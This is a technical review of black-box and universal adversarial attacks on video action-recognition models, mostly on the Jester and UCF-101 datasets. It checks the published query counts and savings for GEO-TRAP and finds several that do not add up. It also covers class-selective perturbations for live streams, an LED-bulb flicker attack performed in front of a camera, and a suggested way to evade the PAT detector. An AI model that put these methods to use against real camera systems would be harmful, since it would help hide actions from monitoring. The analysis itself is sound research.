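GEO-TRAP's untargeted attack on TPN succeeded on 92.4% of videos and, according to the table, took 3,315 queries on average. By Li and colleagues' definition, this average includes failures. If each failure used the full 60,000 queries, the failures alone would add:

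0.076 × 60,000 = 4,560

The average for all videos therefore cannot be as low as 3,315, even if every successful attack used no queries. Li and colleagues give the same figures and definition in their conference slides.

Other versions of the attack on TPN have the same problem. With a budget of 8, the average was 4,518 queries, just under the minimum of 4,560 implied by the failures. With a budget of 10, scaling alone averaged 3,574 queries and the similarity transformation 3,746, both with a success rate of 92.4%. The affine transformation averaged 4,579 with a success rate of 91.6%, but the failures imply an average of at least 5,040. None of GEO-TRAP's targeted averages on Jester has this problem, and its untargeted attack never failed on the other three models.

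Either the failed attacks stopped before the limit or the average leaves out at least some of them. Li and colleagues report early stopping only for the heuristic attack. The published averages on TPN, 3,315 for GEO-TRAP and 6,269 for the sampler, imply a saving of 47%. If both averages cover only successful attacks, counting failures at the limit raises them to about 7,600 and 10,900, and the saving falls to 30%. If only GEO-TRAP's average leaves out failures, its corrected average of about 7,600 is higher than the sampler's 6,269, and GEO-TRAP loses its advantage on TPN.

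Li and colleagues report untargeted savings of 64.78% on C3D, 72.66% on SlowFast and 47.21% on I3D. The same doubt does not apply to these figures, because they match the table and almost every attack on these models succeeded.

### The saving in the abstract

The best-known figure from the paper does not follow from its table. The abstract credits GEO-TRAP with about 73.55% fewer queries than the state of the art on Jester, and the introduction adds that this refers to targeted attacks, with the sampler as the comparison. The table gives these savings:

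| | C3D | SlowFast | TPN | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler, average queries | 26,704 | 33,087 | 63,721 | 39,037 |
| GEO-TRAP, average queries | 6,198 | 7,788 | 41,294 | 19,542 |
| Saving | 76.8% | 76.5% | 35.2% | 49.9% |

The four savings average 59.6%. Calculating the saving from the total queries for all four models, which gives more weight to TPN, lowers the figure to 54%. No single model yields 73.55% at any of the three budgets.

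The introduction reports the saving alongside an improvement of about 1.8 percentage points in the success rate. That improvement matches C3D, where the rate rose from 98.2% to 100%, but the saving on C3D was 76.8%. Across the four models, the success rate improved by an average of 5.3 points. GEO-TRAP does outperform the sampler in targeted attacks, but a saving of about 60% describes its lead better than the abstract does, and the saving on TPN was barely a third.

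### Jester in other attack research

Researchers have mostly tested later attacks on other datasets. *LocalStyleFool* (2024) used UCF-101 and HMDB-51, "similar to most work" on attacking video models, and added Kinetics-700. The later comparisons that include GEO-TRAP, by Wei, Wang and Yan in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* and by Ramesh Babu and colleagues, also omit Jester. The 2021 figures therefore appear to be the latest published success rates on Jester for targeted or untargeted attacks. Researchers still use the dataset, including Qin and Timotijevic for their 2026 gesture recognition system, but they did not attack their models.

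One other study from 2021, Thakur and Li's *PAT*, attacked a Jester model to test a detector. The detector uses the difference between each frame and the average of the frames before and after it. This removes most of the still background and leaves the movement, along with any perturbation that varies from frame to frame. Thakur and Li trained a small network to distinguish differences with random noise from those without it, so the training used no real attacks.

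The victim model, a C3D classifier with 90.3% accuracy, took 16 frames as input, and a white-box attack altered four of them. The detector classified 75.9% of the frames correctly and flagged 80.7% of the attacked videos, compared with 92.9% for the same attack on UCF-101. The rule for flagging a video, which required at least three suspicious frames, may explain some of the gap. On Jester, the detector had to find three of the four altered frames unless it also wrongly flagged an unaltered one, while on UCF-101 the attack altered nine of 40 frames.

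Thakur and Li do not report how often the attack itself succeeded on Jester, so their results cannot confirm or contradict the GEO-TRAP figures. They did not test GEO-TRAP, which alters all 16 frames and moves its noise between them. Their detector cannot detect an attack that adds exactly the same perturbation to every frame, because the subtraction cancels it.

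## One perturbation for every video

GEO-TRAP and the other black-box attacks fit a new perturbation to each video, which takes from a hundred to tens of thousands of queries. An attacker has no time for this on a live stream. Even an attacker with full access to the model would have to repeat many gradient calculations at the camera's frame rate. The attacker can instead compute a universal perturbation in advance and add it to whatever the camera records.

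Li and colleagues (2018) used this approach for their class-selective attack, which hides one action while the model still recognises the others. Li, Neupane and colleagues presented the final version, *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, at the NDSS security conference in 2019. They also considered the simpler trick of replaying old footage. Because the attacker doesn't know when or where the action will happen, they would have to replace the feed from every camera for long periods, and the wrong people or weather in the old footage could reveal the replay.

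To compute the perturbation, Li and colleagues trained a generator, a network that turns 100 random numbers into 16 frames of perturbation with a budget of 10. They added its output to training clips, passed the perturbed clips to C3D, and adjusted the generator to lower the class-selective loss while keeping C3D fixed. After training, the attacker only has to add the same 16 frames to the stream repeatedly.

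On UCF-101, a universal perturbation could preserve most of C3D's accuracy on other classes and still be as effective against the chosen class. A perturbation that was not designed to preserve this accuracy made C3D misclassify 84.0% of "apply lipstick" clips, but C3D correctly classified only 45.2% of other clips. With a perturbation designed to preserve it, C3D misclassified 84.5% of the lipstick clips and correctly classified 88.0% of the others, compared with 91.8% without an attack. These results assume that the attacker knows exactly where each clip begins.

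### The boundary effect

The perturbation's 16 frames, *p*₁ to *p*₁₆, repeat throughout the video. If the classifier's window starts eight frames later than the attacker expected, the clip receives *p*₉ to *p*₁₆ followed by *p*₁ to *p*₈. Such offsets can occur because the attacker does not know where the first window starts, or because the window advances by fewer than 16 frames at a time, as is common. If it advances by one frame, successive clips go through all 16 offsets.

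Li and colleagues call the resulting loss of success the boundary effect. They first measured it with ordinary white-box attacks on UCF-101, computing a separate perturbation for each of the 16 windows that can contain a given frame. When a frame was fifth in one window and ninth in another, its two perturbations had an average correlation of 0.39, where 1 would mean the same pattern. The best change to a frame therefore depends heavily on its position in the window. The success rate fell as the offset grew, then recovered as the offset approached 16 and the perturbation almost lined up again.

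The universal perturbation had the same weakness. On one lipstick clip, it worked at offsets of 0, 1, 2 and 15 frames and failed at the other 12. Li and colleagues had already trained it on clips that began at different points in the videos, but this did not help because *p*₁ always fell on the first frame of the clip. The training also had to vary the order of the perturbation.

### Training on every shift

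Li and colleagues therefore put an extra step between the generator and C3D. It moves the last *o* frames of the perturbation to the front, which is called a cyclic shift. If *p*⁽ᵒ⁾ is the shifted perturbation and *q*(·) is the probability that C3D gives to a clip's correct label, the loss becomes:

*L* = Σₒ [ λ · Σ −log(1 − *q*(*x* + *p*⁽ᵒ⁾)) + Σ −log *q*(*x* + *p*⁽ᵒ⁾) ]

The outer sum covers all 16 shifts, and the two inner sums come from the original class-selective loss. Li and colleagues explain in their conference slides that, in practice, they shifted the perturbation by a random offset during training.

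On UCF-101, the shift-trained perturbation hid 84% of lipstick clips on average over all offsets, compared with 68.3% for the version without shift training. C3D recognised 87.5% of other clips with the shift-trained version and 84.2% with the other. Li and colleagues later swap the 84% and 87.5%. The first order is more likely right, because they also say that the shift-trained version hid slightly less than the 84.5% that the other version hid when perfectly aligned.

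### Hiding one Jester gesture

For Jester, Li and colleagues chose two gestures to hide. "Sliding hand right" closely resembles "sliding two fingers right", while no other gesture involves a motion much like "shaking hand". The rates below are for their C3D model, averaged over all offsets for the two 16-frame perturbations.

| Gesture to hide | Perturbation | Gesture missed | Other gestures recognised |
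|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding hand right | None | 12.9% | 90.4% |
| Sliding hand right | Without shift training | 52.42% | 82.36% |
| Sliding hand right | With shift training | 85.14% | 81.03% |
| Sliding hand right | One repeated frame | 84.64% | 80.04% |
| Shaking hand | None | 6.3% | 89.9% |
| Shaking hand | Without shift training | 57.78% (doubtful) | not stated |
| Shaking hand | With shift training | 79.03% | 57.78% (probable) |
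| Shaking hand | One repeated frame | 70.92% | 54.83% |

For "sliding hand right", shift training raised the share of missed clips by almost 33 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the other gestures by about one point. The comparison is fair because Li and colleagues set λ to 1.5 without shift training and 1 with it, so that both versions reduced accuracy on the other gestures by similar amounts.

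For "shaking hand", Li and colleagues report 57.78% twice, first as the share of "shaking hand" clips missed without shift training, then as the share of other gestures recognised with shift training. One is probably a copying error, since two separate measurements are unlikely to agree to two decimal places.

The second meaning fits the rest of their account better. They say the attack on "shaking hand" did worse "especially" on the other gestures. They also call the result for one repeated frame, where C3D recognised 54.83% of other gestures, slightly worse than the shift-trained result, but a drop from about 80% to 54.83% would not be slight. On that reading, the true miss rate without shift training is unknown, and so is the benefit of shift training for this gesture.

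If 57.78% is the rate at which C3D correctly classified other gestures, the attack on "shaking hand" was not stealthy, because C3D misclassified about 42% of those gestures, four times as many as without an attack. Li and colleagues consider the stealth here "reasonably high", although they had rejected the unprotected perturbation on UCF-101 because it left only 45.2% of other clips correctly classified.

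Even in the better case, the attack would cause many visible errors. If all 27 gestures were equally common on a stream, the attack would make C3D misclassify about 3.4 gestures of other kinds for every "sliding hand right" it made C3D miss. For "shaking hand", the ratio would be about 11.5 to one. It would be worse for a rare action such as shoplifting, since the perturbation would affect many more harmless actions for each theft it hid.

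### One repeated frame and the similar neighbour

A perturbation that repeats a single frame avoids the boundary effect, because shifting it in time changes nothing. It is also a sixteenth of the size. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put it on a transparent foil over the camera lens, though they tested it only digitally.

With the repeated frame, the model misclassified 87.6% of lipstick clips in UCF-101 and correctly classified 83.4% of other clips, close to the results with the shift-trained perturbation. The repeated frame also did almost as well on "sliding hand right", but on "shaking hand" its miss rate was 70.92%, compared with 79.03% for the shift-trained perturbation.

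Li and colleagues attribute the difference to whether another action closely resembles the original. An attack can turn "sliding hand right" into "sliding two fingers right" by changing how the hand looks while leaving most of the apparent movement alone, and repeating one perturbation frame throughout the clip can do this. "Shaking hand" has no such similar action, so the attack has to disrupt how the model processes movement, which is easier if the perturbation changes from frame to frame. In their slides, they add that the repeated frame pushes clips towards the most similar action.

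The shift-trained perturbations fit this explanation. On UCF-101, where appearance is often enough to identify the action, the frames of the perturbation looked similar, while on Jester they changed more over time.

C3D already missed more "sliding hand right" clips than "shaking hand" clips before the attack, which explains part of the gap between the two gestures. Assuming the clips it missed stayed misclassified, the shift-trained perturbation made C3D misclassify 83% of the "sliding hand right" clips it had recognised and 78% of the "shaking hand" clips. For the repeated frame, the shares were 82% and 69%. Most of the gap therefore remains.

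Sampling chance is unlikely to explain it either, as the test set has roughly 550 clips per gesture. But comparing two gestures cannot isolate the effect of a neighbour, because the gestures differ in other ways, such as how long and how fast the hand moves. A stronger test would hide each of the 27 gestures in turn and check whether the easiest to hide are those that C3D already confuses with another gesture. Recording the wrong labels would also show whether "sliding hand right" became "sliding two fingers right".

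### Flickering the whole picture

An even simpler attack leaves out any pattern within the frame. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2021) adds one colour offset to every pixel of a frame and a different offset to the next frame, so the picture flickers slightly in brightness and colour. The victim model was the colour stream of I3D, trained on Kinetics-400. Its input is 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 13.5 million values, but the attack needs only three numbers per frame, 270 in all.

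The attack is white-box and uses the margin loss that appears in GEO-TRAP's untargeted attack. To keep the flicker hard to see, it penalises both thickness (the size of the offsets) and roughness (how abruptly they change over time). For a video of someone juggling, minimising only the thickness gave an average offset of 3.0% of the pixel range. Minimising only the roughness raised this to 7.5%, yet the flicker was less noticeable because it changed more smoothly.

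When Pony and colleagues computed a separate flicker for each video, the untargeted attack succeeded on every one of several hundred videos, with an average offset of 1.0%, or about 2.6 out of 255. *Patternless Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Networks* (Naeh, Pony and Mannor, 2020), an earlier version of the work, also trained flickers that worked at any starting frame of a single video. These still succeeded every time, but the average offset rose to 3.3%. The earlier version also defines a targeted attack on single videos, but its results table lists only untargeted ones.

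#### Universal versions

A flicker that works on many videos has to be much stronger. Pony and colleagues trained one for each of 100 Kinetics classes. On average, these flickers fooled I3D on 90.2% of new videos from their class, with an average offset of 13%. Results varied widely between classes, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points. The attack is not class-selective, because the loss does not penalize fooling the model on videos of other classes.

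A single flicker for all classes succeeded on 93.0% of 5,000 test videos. Pony and colleagues trained a time-invariant version with random cyclic shifts, much as Li and colleagues had done, and it succeeded on 83.1%. The average offsets were 15.5% and 18.0% respectively, or about 40 and 46 out of 255, far above the budget of 10 in most of the Jester tests.

Pony and colleagues also tested the universal flicker under different limits on its largest offset. As a control, they used random flicker that switched between the universal flicker's lowest and highest offsets.

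| Largest offset | Computed flicker | Random flicker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 13 out of 255) | 26.2% | 12.2% |
| 10% (about 26) | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 15% (about 38) | 78.1% | 34.2% |
| 20% (51) | 93.0% | 48.0% |

The computed flicker was about twice as effective as the random one at every limit. But at the highest limit, random flicker fooled I3D on almost half the videos, so the computed flicker's 93.0% success rate partly reflects how strongly the attack disturbs the picture. At a limit of 13 out of 255, which is looser than the usual 8 or 10, the computed flicker succeeded on only about a quarter of the videos.

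The same caution applies to transfer attacks. With a limit of 20%, a flicker computed on one 18-layer network, R(2+1)D, fooled a related network, R3D, on 74.6% of videos. R3D's own flicker fooled it on 90.3%, but that flicker still fooled it on 57.6% after Pony and colleagues randomly shuffled the offsets.

The only targeted success rate comes from the 2020 version. Naeh and colleagues trained a universal flicker to make I3D give every video the same chosen label, and it succeeded on 84.1% of videos, compared with 92.1% for the untargeted flicker. The difference is hard to interpret because the targeted flicker also had a smaller average offset (11.6% instead of 15.5%) and a different loss. They also tried only one target label, which they do not name, and they warn that others may need stronger flicker.

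#### The light bulb test

Because the flicker has no pattern within the frame, a lamp can produce it. Pony and colleagues controlled a coloured LED bulb over Wi-Fi while a person performed actions in front of a camera. They set the bulb to about half its maximum brightness so that it could get brighter or dimmer, and corrected for differences between the bulb's colours and the camera's response. They also smoothed the flicker, since a bulb cannot change instantly.

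In one version of the test, they recorded the scene beforehand and computed a time-invariant flicker for it. I3D then labelled a person ironing as "drawing" while the lamp flickered. The label changed after a delay, because the model's 90-frame window first had to fill with altered frames, and the correct label returned after a similar delay once the attack ended. In the other version, they used the universal flicker without any knowledge of the scene.

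Pony and colleagues present videos of both versions but report no success rate, so the test shows only that the attack can work outside a computer. They acknowledge that people can see the universal flicker, although someone in the room might mistake it for a faulty lamp.

### Detecting the perturbation

PAT, the detector that compares each frame with the average of its neighbours, is the only defence here with results on Jester, but Thakur and Li tested it against the attack by Li and colleagues only on UCF-101. On Jester, they used a different attack that altered only four frames, so their result does not show whether PAT would catch a perturbation that hides "sliding hand right".

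On UCF-101, PAT detected 83.5% of the frames altered by Li and colleagues' attack and flagged 88.3% of the videos. The attack altered all 40 frames of each video, and PAT flags a video after three suspicious frames. If PAT had detected each frame independently with a probability of 83.5%, it would have flagged nearly every video. The missed frames must therefore be concentrated in the unflagged videos, where PAT detected at most two of the 40 frames.

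PAT depends on training with noise of many strengths. When Thakur and Li used a single strength, it detected at most 64.7% of altered frames. They chose the three-frame rule because a lower threshold flagged more clean videos and a higher one missed more attacks. They give no false alarm rate for Jester, though that rate would matter on a live stream, where most clips are clean.

Thakur and Li did not test PAT against an attacker who knew about it and tried to avoid it, though an earlier detector, *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019), had been tested that way. AdvIT uses optical flow to predict a frame from earlier ones, then checks whether the model responds the same way to the predicted and actual frames.

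Besides the repeated frame, which PAT's subtraction cancels, a smooth flicker might also evade it. Let *δ*ₜ be the perturbation of frame *t*. After the subtraction, what remains of it is:

(*δ*ₜ₋₁ + *δ*ₜ₊₁)/2 − *δ*ₜ

For a flicker, this is half the quantity that one of Pony and colleagues' roughness penalties keeps small. An attacker could therefore make the flicker harder for PAT to detect by giving that penalty more weight, though the flicker might then fool the model on fewer videos.

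## Why a chosen label costs more, and why the cost depends on the dataset

On Jester, GEO-TRAP produced a chosen label almost as often as it produced any wrong label, but producing the chosen label took 4 to 15 times as many queries. When Li and colleagues (2021) ran the same tests on UCF-101, requiring a chosen label also lowered the success rate, by as much as 36 percentage points on one model.

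### The UCF-101 results

Li and colleagues picked one correctly classified video from each of the 101 classes and kept the other settings from Jester, including the budget of 10 and the limits of 60,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 200,000 for targeted ones. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Goal and attack | C3D | SlowFast | TPN | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
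| Untargeted, heuristic | 70.2%, 5,206 | 87.2%, 3,507 | 71.8%, 6,539 | 84.7%, 6,949 |
| Untargeted, sampler | 81.6%, 14,336 | 97.2%, 4,673 | 75.8%, 20,369 | 94.4%, 7,400 |
| Untargeted, GEO-TRAP | 86.2%, 11,490 | 98.8%, 1,547 | 76.1%, 17,716 | 97.4%, 4,887 |
| Targeted, heuristic | 29.0%, 26,741 | 61.4%, 22,152 | 36.4%, 71,828 | 43.7%, 92,244 |
| Targeted, sampler | 71.1%, 100,467 | 86.0%, 57,126 | 31.6%, 151,409 | 59.6%, 96,498 |
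| Targeted, GEO-TRAP | 85.8%, 71,820 | 95.0%, 21,878 | 40.0%, 141,629 | 74.6%, 76,708 |

GEO-TRAP had the highest success rate in all eight comparisons. In targeted attacks, its success rate across the four models was on average 12 percentage points higher than the sampler's, compared with 5 points higher on Jester. But it used on average 29% fewer queries than the sampler, compared with 60% fewer on Jester.

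GEO-TRAP's success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks differed by less than half a percentage point on C3D, about 4 points on SlowFast, 23 on I3D and 36 on TPN. The targeted attacks were allowed more than three times as many queries, so the gaps would probably have been wider with equal limits.

The TPN results are noisy. The sampler's targeted success rate on TPN was 35.0% with a budget of 8, 31.6% with 10 and 45.0% with 16. Any perturbation that fits a budget of 8 also fits a budget of 10, so the drop at 10 must come from chance in the search, the target labels or the choice of videos.

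These tests also appear to have covered far fewer than 101 videos. GEO-TRAP's published targeted rates on TPN at the three budgets match 7 successes out of 19, 8 out of 20 and 10 out of 22, and the sampler's match 7 out of 20, 6 out of 19 and 9 out of 20. Doubling both the successes and the videos would give the same rates, but only one of the six rates is possible with 101 videos. If the test used 20 videos, the 95% confidence interval for GEO-TRAP's 40.0% runs from 22% to 61%.

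### The cost ratio between the two goals

Dividing GEO-TRAP's targeted average by its untargeted average gives the extra cost of a chosen label. The last column leaves out failed attacks.

| Model | Jester | UCF-101 | UCF-101, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 3.9 | 6.3 | 14 |
| SlowFast | 14.9 | 14.1 | 15 |
| TPN | 12.5 (doubtful) | 8.0 | 12 |
| I3D | 12.2 | 15.7 | 10 |

The Jester ratio for TPN is doubtful because the untargeted average behind it is too low to include failures at the full limit.

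The last column assumes that every failed attack used all its queries. Li and colleagues' UCF-101 figures are consistent with this. Across both goals, all four models and all three budgets, each of the 48 average query counts for GEO-TRAP and the sampler is at least as high as the minimum implied by the failed attacks alone.

On this assumption, a successful targeted attack took about 51,000 queries on C3D, 13,000 on SlowFast, 54,000 on TPN and 35,000 on I3D. TPN's overall average of 141,629 is therefore much higher than C3D's mainly because more attacks on TPN failed. The 54,000 covers only the 40% of TPN videos that the attack fooled, so it understates what a typical video would need. The others would need more than 200,000 queries or may have no solution within the budget.

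Excluding failed attacks narrows the range of the four UCF-101 ratios to between 10 and 15. Much of the apparent variation between models came from the two query limits. A failed untargeted attack on C3D added 60,000 queries to a total made up mostly of successes that needed few queries, which raised the untargeted average and lowered the ratio.

### Why a chosen label costs more

The simplest explanation is that targeted attacks have fewer solutions to find, since every targeted solution is also an untargeted one. A larger budget should then help targeted attacks more, because it lets them reach more distant labels. Li and colleagues found this pattern on UCF-101, where raising the budget from 8 to 16 lifted GEO-TRAP's targeted success rate from 59.3% to 86.0% on I3D and from 82.5% to 98.0% on C3D. The untargeted rates rose by only 1 and 2 points.

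GEO-TRAP's first estimate of the gradient was slightly closer to the true gradient in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.0026 for targeted attacks against 0.0024 for untargeted ones on UCF-101, and 0.0020 against 0.0015 on Jester. A worse first estimate therefore does not explain why targeted attacks need more queries. The extra queries must come later, either because the search takes a longer route or because its gradient estimates get worse along the way.

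The loss function may account for some of the extra queries that targeted attacks need. GEO-TRAP's targeted attacks use cross-entropy, while its untargeted attacks use a margin between two probabilities. In *Motion-Excited Sampler*, untargeted attacks on I3D with UCF-101 averaged 17,362 queries with cross-entropy (80% success), 13,217 with a probability margin (90%) and 6,876 with a margin between the scores before the softmax (100%). The choice of loss mattered much less on Kinetics-400, where the averages ranged from 2,423 to 3,452. Nobody has reported the same comparison for targeted attacks on these models, but a better loss might bring their query counts closer to those of untargeted attacks, especially on UCF-101.

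#### When the attacker can change only a patch

Patch attacks, which visibly alter only a small part of the picture, show the effect of a limited set of changes more clearly. Cao, Zhao and colleagues, in *LogoStyleFool* (2024), tested three earlier patch attacks and their own on 100 UCF-101 videos. These are the success rates on C3D:

| Attack | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-watermark, a transparent watermark | 2% | 46% |
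| PatchAttack, coloured rectangles | 6% | 71% |
| BSC, comments placed over the video | 16% | 83% |
| LogoStyleFool without its final stage | 9% | 81% |
| LogoStyleFool, complete | 49% | 97% |

PatchAttack and BSC use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward, to choose properties such as a patch's position. Cao, Zhao and colleagues argue that these choices leave too small a search space for a targeted attack. When BSC's reward stopped improving, the target label's probability was usually still very low. Testing more patches at a time used more queries without greatly improving the success rate.

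LogoStyleFool has the same weakness until its final stage. Reinforcement learning picks a logo, a style, a size and a position, and the result fools C3D on 81% of videos but produces the target label on only 9%. The final stage adjusts the pixels inside the logo, which raises the targeted rate to 49% but increases the average number of queries from about 2,700 to 26,400.

The final stage changes both the available patches and the search method, so this test cannot show which of the two limited the earlier attacks. Tang and colleagues made a more useful comparison in 2024, when they extended LogoStyleFool into the Stylized Logo Attack (SLA). They also tested Sparse-RS, which sets the colours inside a patch by random search. With a patch covering 5% of the frame, Sparse-RS produced the target label on 57% of UCF-101 videos with C3D and 53% with I3D. A small patch can therefore produce a chosen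 label on more than half of the videos if the attacker can set its pixels freely.

SLA succeeded in 65% of targeted attacks on C3D and 55% on I3D, compared with 96% and 97% of untargeted attacks. Before its final stage, the targeted success rates were only 11% and 8%. Its average query counts are not comparable with GEO-TRAP's. SLA reported an average of 9,288 queries for targeted attacks on C3D, but the 35% of attacks that failed would have added 105,000 to that average if each had been counted at the full limit of 300,000 queries.

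SLA normally takes the logo's style from a picture that the victim model already assigns to the target class. When Tang and colleagues used random pictures instead, the targeted success rate on C3D fell from 65% to 31%, while the untargeted rate fell only from 96% to 92%. Features of the target class therefore help a targeted attack much more than an untargeted one.

Recent work on still images has found targeted attacks that need far fewer queries. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) calls the targeted goal "substantially more challenging", yet its attack produced the target label on 93.7% of ImageNet tests against the classifier DenseNet-169, with an average of 2.12 queries. Two older attacks succeeded on less than 13% and needed hundreds of queries. GEO-TRAP's ratios of 4 to 16 describe one search method from 2021, and a different method could have a very different ratio.

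### Why UCF-101 costs more than Jester

On average, GEO-TRAP needed 3 to 7 times as many queries on UCF-101 as on Jester for untargeted attacks, and 3 to 12 times as many for targeted attacks.

| UCF-101 average divided by Jester average | C3D | SlowFast | TPN | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 7.2 | 3.0 | 5.3 (doubtful) | 3.1 |
| Targeted | 11.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The quality of the first gradient estimate does not explain this either, since the cosines were higher on UCF-101 for both goals.

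#### The number of labels

Both targeted and untargeted attacks took more queries on UCF-101 than on Jester. The comparison is cleanest on SlowFast, where few attacks failed. Leaving out those failures, a success on UCF-101 took 1.6 times as many queries as on Jester for either goal. The number of classes therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason for the increase. UCF-101 has 101 classes and Jester 27, so a random target label may be less like the correct one on UCF-101, but this should mostly affect targeted attacks. An untargeted attacker can take the nearest wrong label, and extra labels should if anything make one easier to find. Only on C3D did targeted attacks show a clearly larger increase, by a factor of 8.2 against 2.3 for untargeted ones, again leaving out failures.

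*StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) provides a test without gestures. The attack changes a video's style to match another picture, then makes small changes until the label is wrong. It was run on 100 videos each from UCF-101 and HMDB-51, which has 51 classes of similar everyday actions. The attack succeeded on every video, so failures do not distort the averages.

| Model and goal | HMDB-51 | UCF-101 | Ratio |
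|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, untargeted | 1,526 | 3,811 | 2.5 |
| C3D, targeted | 35,232 | 65,066 | 1.8 |
| I3D, untargeted | 2,013 | 6,643 | 3.3 |
| I3D, targeted | 23,556 | 30,876 | 1.3 |

Both targeted and untargeted attacks again needed more queries on the dataset with more labels, but the increase was larger for untargeted attacks, the opposite of what a larger choice of labels should cause. V-BAD, the heuristic attack and an image attack extended to video showed the same order in the same tests, although the limit of 300,000 queries lowered some of their targeted averages.

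SLA's results on four datasets fit the label-count explanation better:

| Dataset | Classes | C3D, targeted | C3D, untargeted | I3D, targeted | I3D, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 | 51 | 76% | 98% | 66% | 100% |
| UCF-101 | 101 | 65% | 96% | 55% | 97% |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | 39% | 97% | 33% | 95% |
| Kinetics-700 | 700 | 54% | 98% | 35% | 96% |

The targeted rate fell by half between 51 and 400 classes, while the untargeted rate barely changed. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of labels. Kinetics-700 does not fit the trend, since the targeted rate on C3D was 15 points higher there than on Kinetics-400, despite the 300 additional classes. I3D also received larger inputs on Kinetics-400 than on the other datasets, though C3D's input size stayed the same. The number of labels probably has some effect on targeted attacks, but it cannot explain the gap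 between UCF-101 and Jester in untargeted attacks.

#### Clean accuracy

*Motion-Excited Sampler* concludes from tests on four datasets that a model that is more accurate on unaltered videos is likely to be more robust. Untargeted attacks on I3D needed the fewest queries on Something-Something V2, where the model was 50% accurate, and the most on UCF-101, where it was 94% accurate. HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400, with accuracies of 68% and 70%, fell in between. The StyleFool tests follow the same pattern, as both victim models were more accurate on UCF-101 than on HMDB-51.

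In Li and colleagues' tests, the order is reversed. All four models were more accurate on Jester (about 90%) than on UCF-101 (72% to 85%), but they were also easier to attack on Jester. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't explain why UCF-101 was harder to attack in these tests.

Accuracy could have only an indirect effect, because the attackers used only videos that the model classified correctly. A more direct measure would be the margin by which the correct label outscored the next one on each attacked video. A model can get 90% of gestures right by small margins, which would make an untargeted attack easy. None of these studies reports the margins.

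#### Appearance and movement

Li and colleagues note that movement distinguishes the gestures in Jester, while on UCF-101 the setting and objects also help identify the action. An attack on a gesture may therefore need to disturb only the model's response to movement, while an attack on "apply lipstick" may also have to outweigh a face and a lipstick visible in every frame. This would explain why both targeted and untargeted attacks are easier on Jester.

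Something-Something V2 offers a partial test, because it has 174 classes but depends heavily on movement. If the number of classes mattered most, targeted attacks there should need more queries than on UCF-101. Against I3D, the sampler needed fewer than 25,000 queries with a budget of about 13. On Jester, it averaged 39,037 queries with a budget of 10 and 25,308 with 16, and on UCF-101 it averaged 96,498 and 70,707 with the same budgets. The query count on Something-Something V2 is therefore much closer to Jester's than to UCF-101's. However, the I3D networks came from different papers, and the one for Something-Something V2 was right only half the time, so weak predictions may have made it easy to fool.

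A second victim model in *Motion-Excited Sampler* makes low confidence a more plausible explanation for the difference between datasets. TSN2D applies a 2D network to frames sampled from the video, so it has little access to movement. Yet attacking it took by far the fewest queries on Something-Something V2, at 244 with motion vectors, compared with 5,353 on UCF-101. Disturbing the model's response to movement can hardly explain that gap. Its accuracy on Something-Something V2 was 35%, which is consistent with low confidence.

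These comparisons rule out the number of labels and clean accuracy as complete explanations. They cannot separate the effect of movement from the effect of small margins, because Jester has fewer classes than UCF-101, more similar-looking videos, and about eleven times as many recordings. One way to separate them would be to train the same network on 27 of Something-Something V2's classes and then on all 174, record the margins, and run both kinds of attack each time. This would change the number of labels while keeping the same kind of video.

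## How a model samples time, and where that makes it weak

Attack success depends on the model as well as the dataset. On UCF-101, GEO-TRAP's targeted attacks succeeded on 95% of videos against SlowFast and 40% against TPN. One possible reason is that models do not use all the frames of a clip equally. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Just One Moment* by altering one frame at a time. They found that I3D and SlowFast depend much more on some frames than on others, and traced the vulnerable frames to particular parts of each network.

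### Altering one frame out of 32

The one-frame attack is untargeted and white-box. Like a standard attack, it takes 30 small sign-gradient steps, but it changes only one of the clip's 32 frames. Hwang and colleagues (2020) tried every frame position, using 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos (ten per class) and pretrained models from MMAction2. They tested I3D (an inflated ResNet-50), SlowFast, and ir-CSN, a 152-layer network that splits its 3D filters into parts that need less computation.

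On I3D, the attack worked far better on every fourth frame from 3 to 31 than on the frames between them. On SlowFast, the weak frames were every fourth frame from 1 to 29. ir-CSN had no such pattern.

#### I3D

The first layer of this I3D has filters that span five frames and move two frames at a time, so 32 frames become 16 sets of features. The pooling layer that follows also moves two steps at a time and keeps only eight of the 16. Together, the two layers have a stride of four frames.

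The stride of four matters more because each filter weights its five frames unequally. The average size of the filter weights, from the first frame to the fifth, is 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the fifth frame has almost 60% of the total weight.

These two facts are enough to predict the weak frames. With the usual padding of two blank frames at the start, the eight sets of features that survive pooling come from windows centred on frames 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29. The fifth frame of each window comes two frames after the centre, which gives 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31. Adding up the weights for each frame over all eight windows gives:

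| Frames | Total weight |
|---|---|
| 3, 7, 11, … 27 | 0.11 |
| 31 | 0.10 |
| 2, 6, 10, … 30 | 0.03 |
| 1, 5, 9, … 29 | 0.02 |
| 4, 8, 12, … 28 | 0.01 |
| 32 | 0 |

By this calculation, changing frame 32 should have no effect. But the weights do not fully explain which frames are vulnerable, since frame 31 was the most vulnerable despite having slightly less weight than the other vulnerable frames.

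The uneven weights are specific to this trained network, not part of the I3D design. Inflation initially gives every frame in a filter the same weight, so the imbalance presumably arose during training. Another I3D could have different weak frames, or less pronounced ones.

#### SlowFast and ir-CSN

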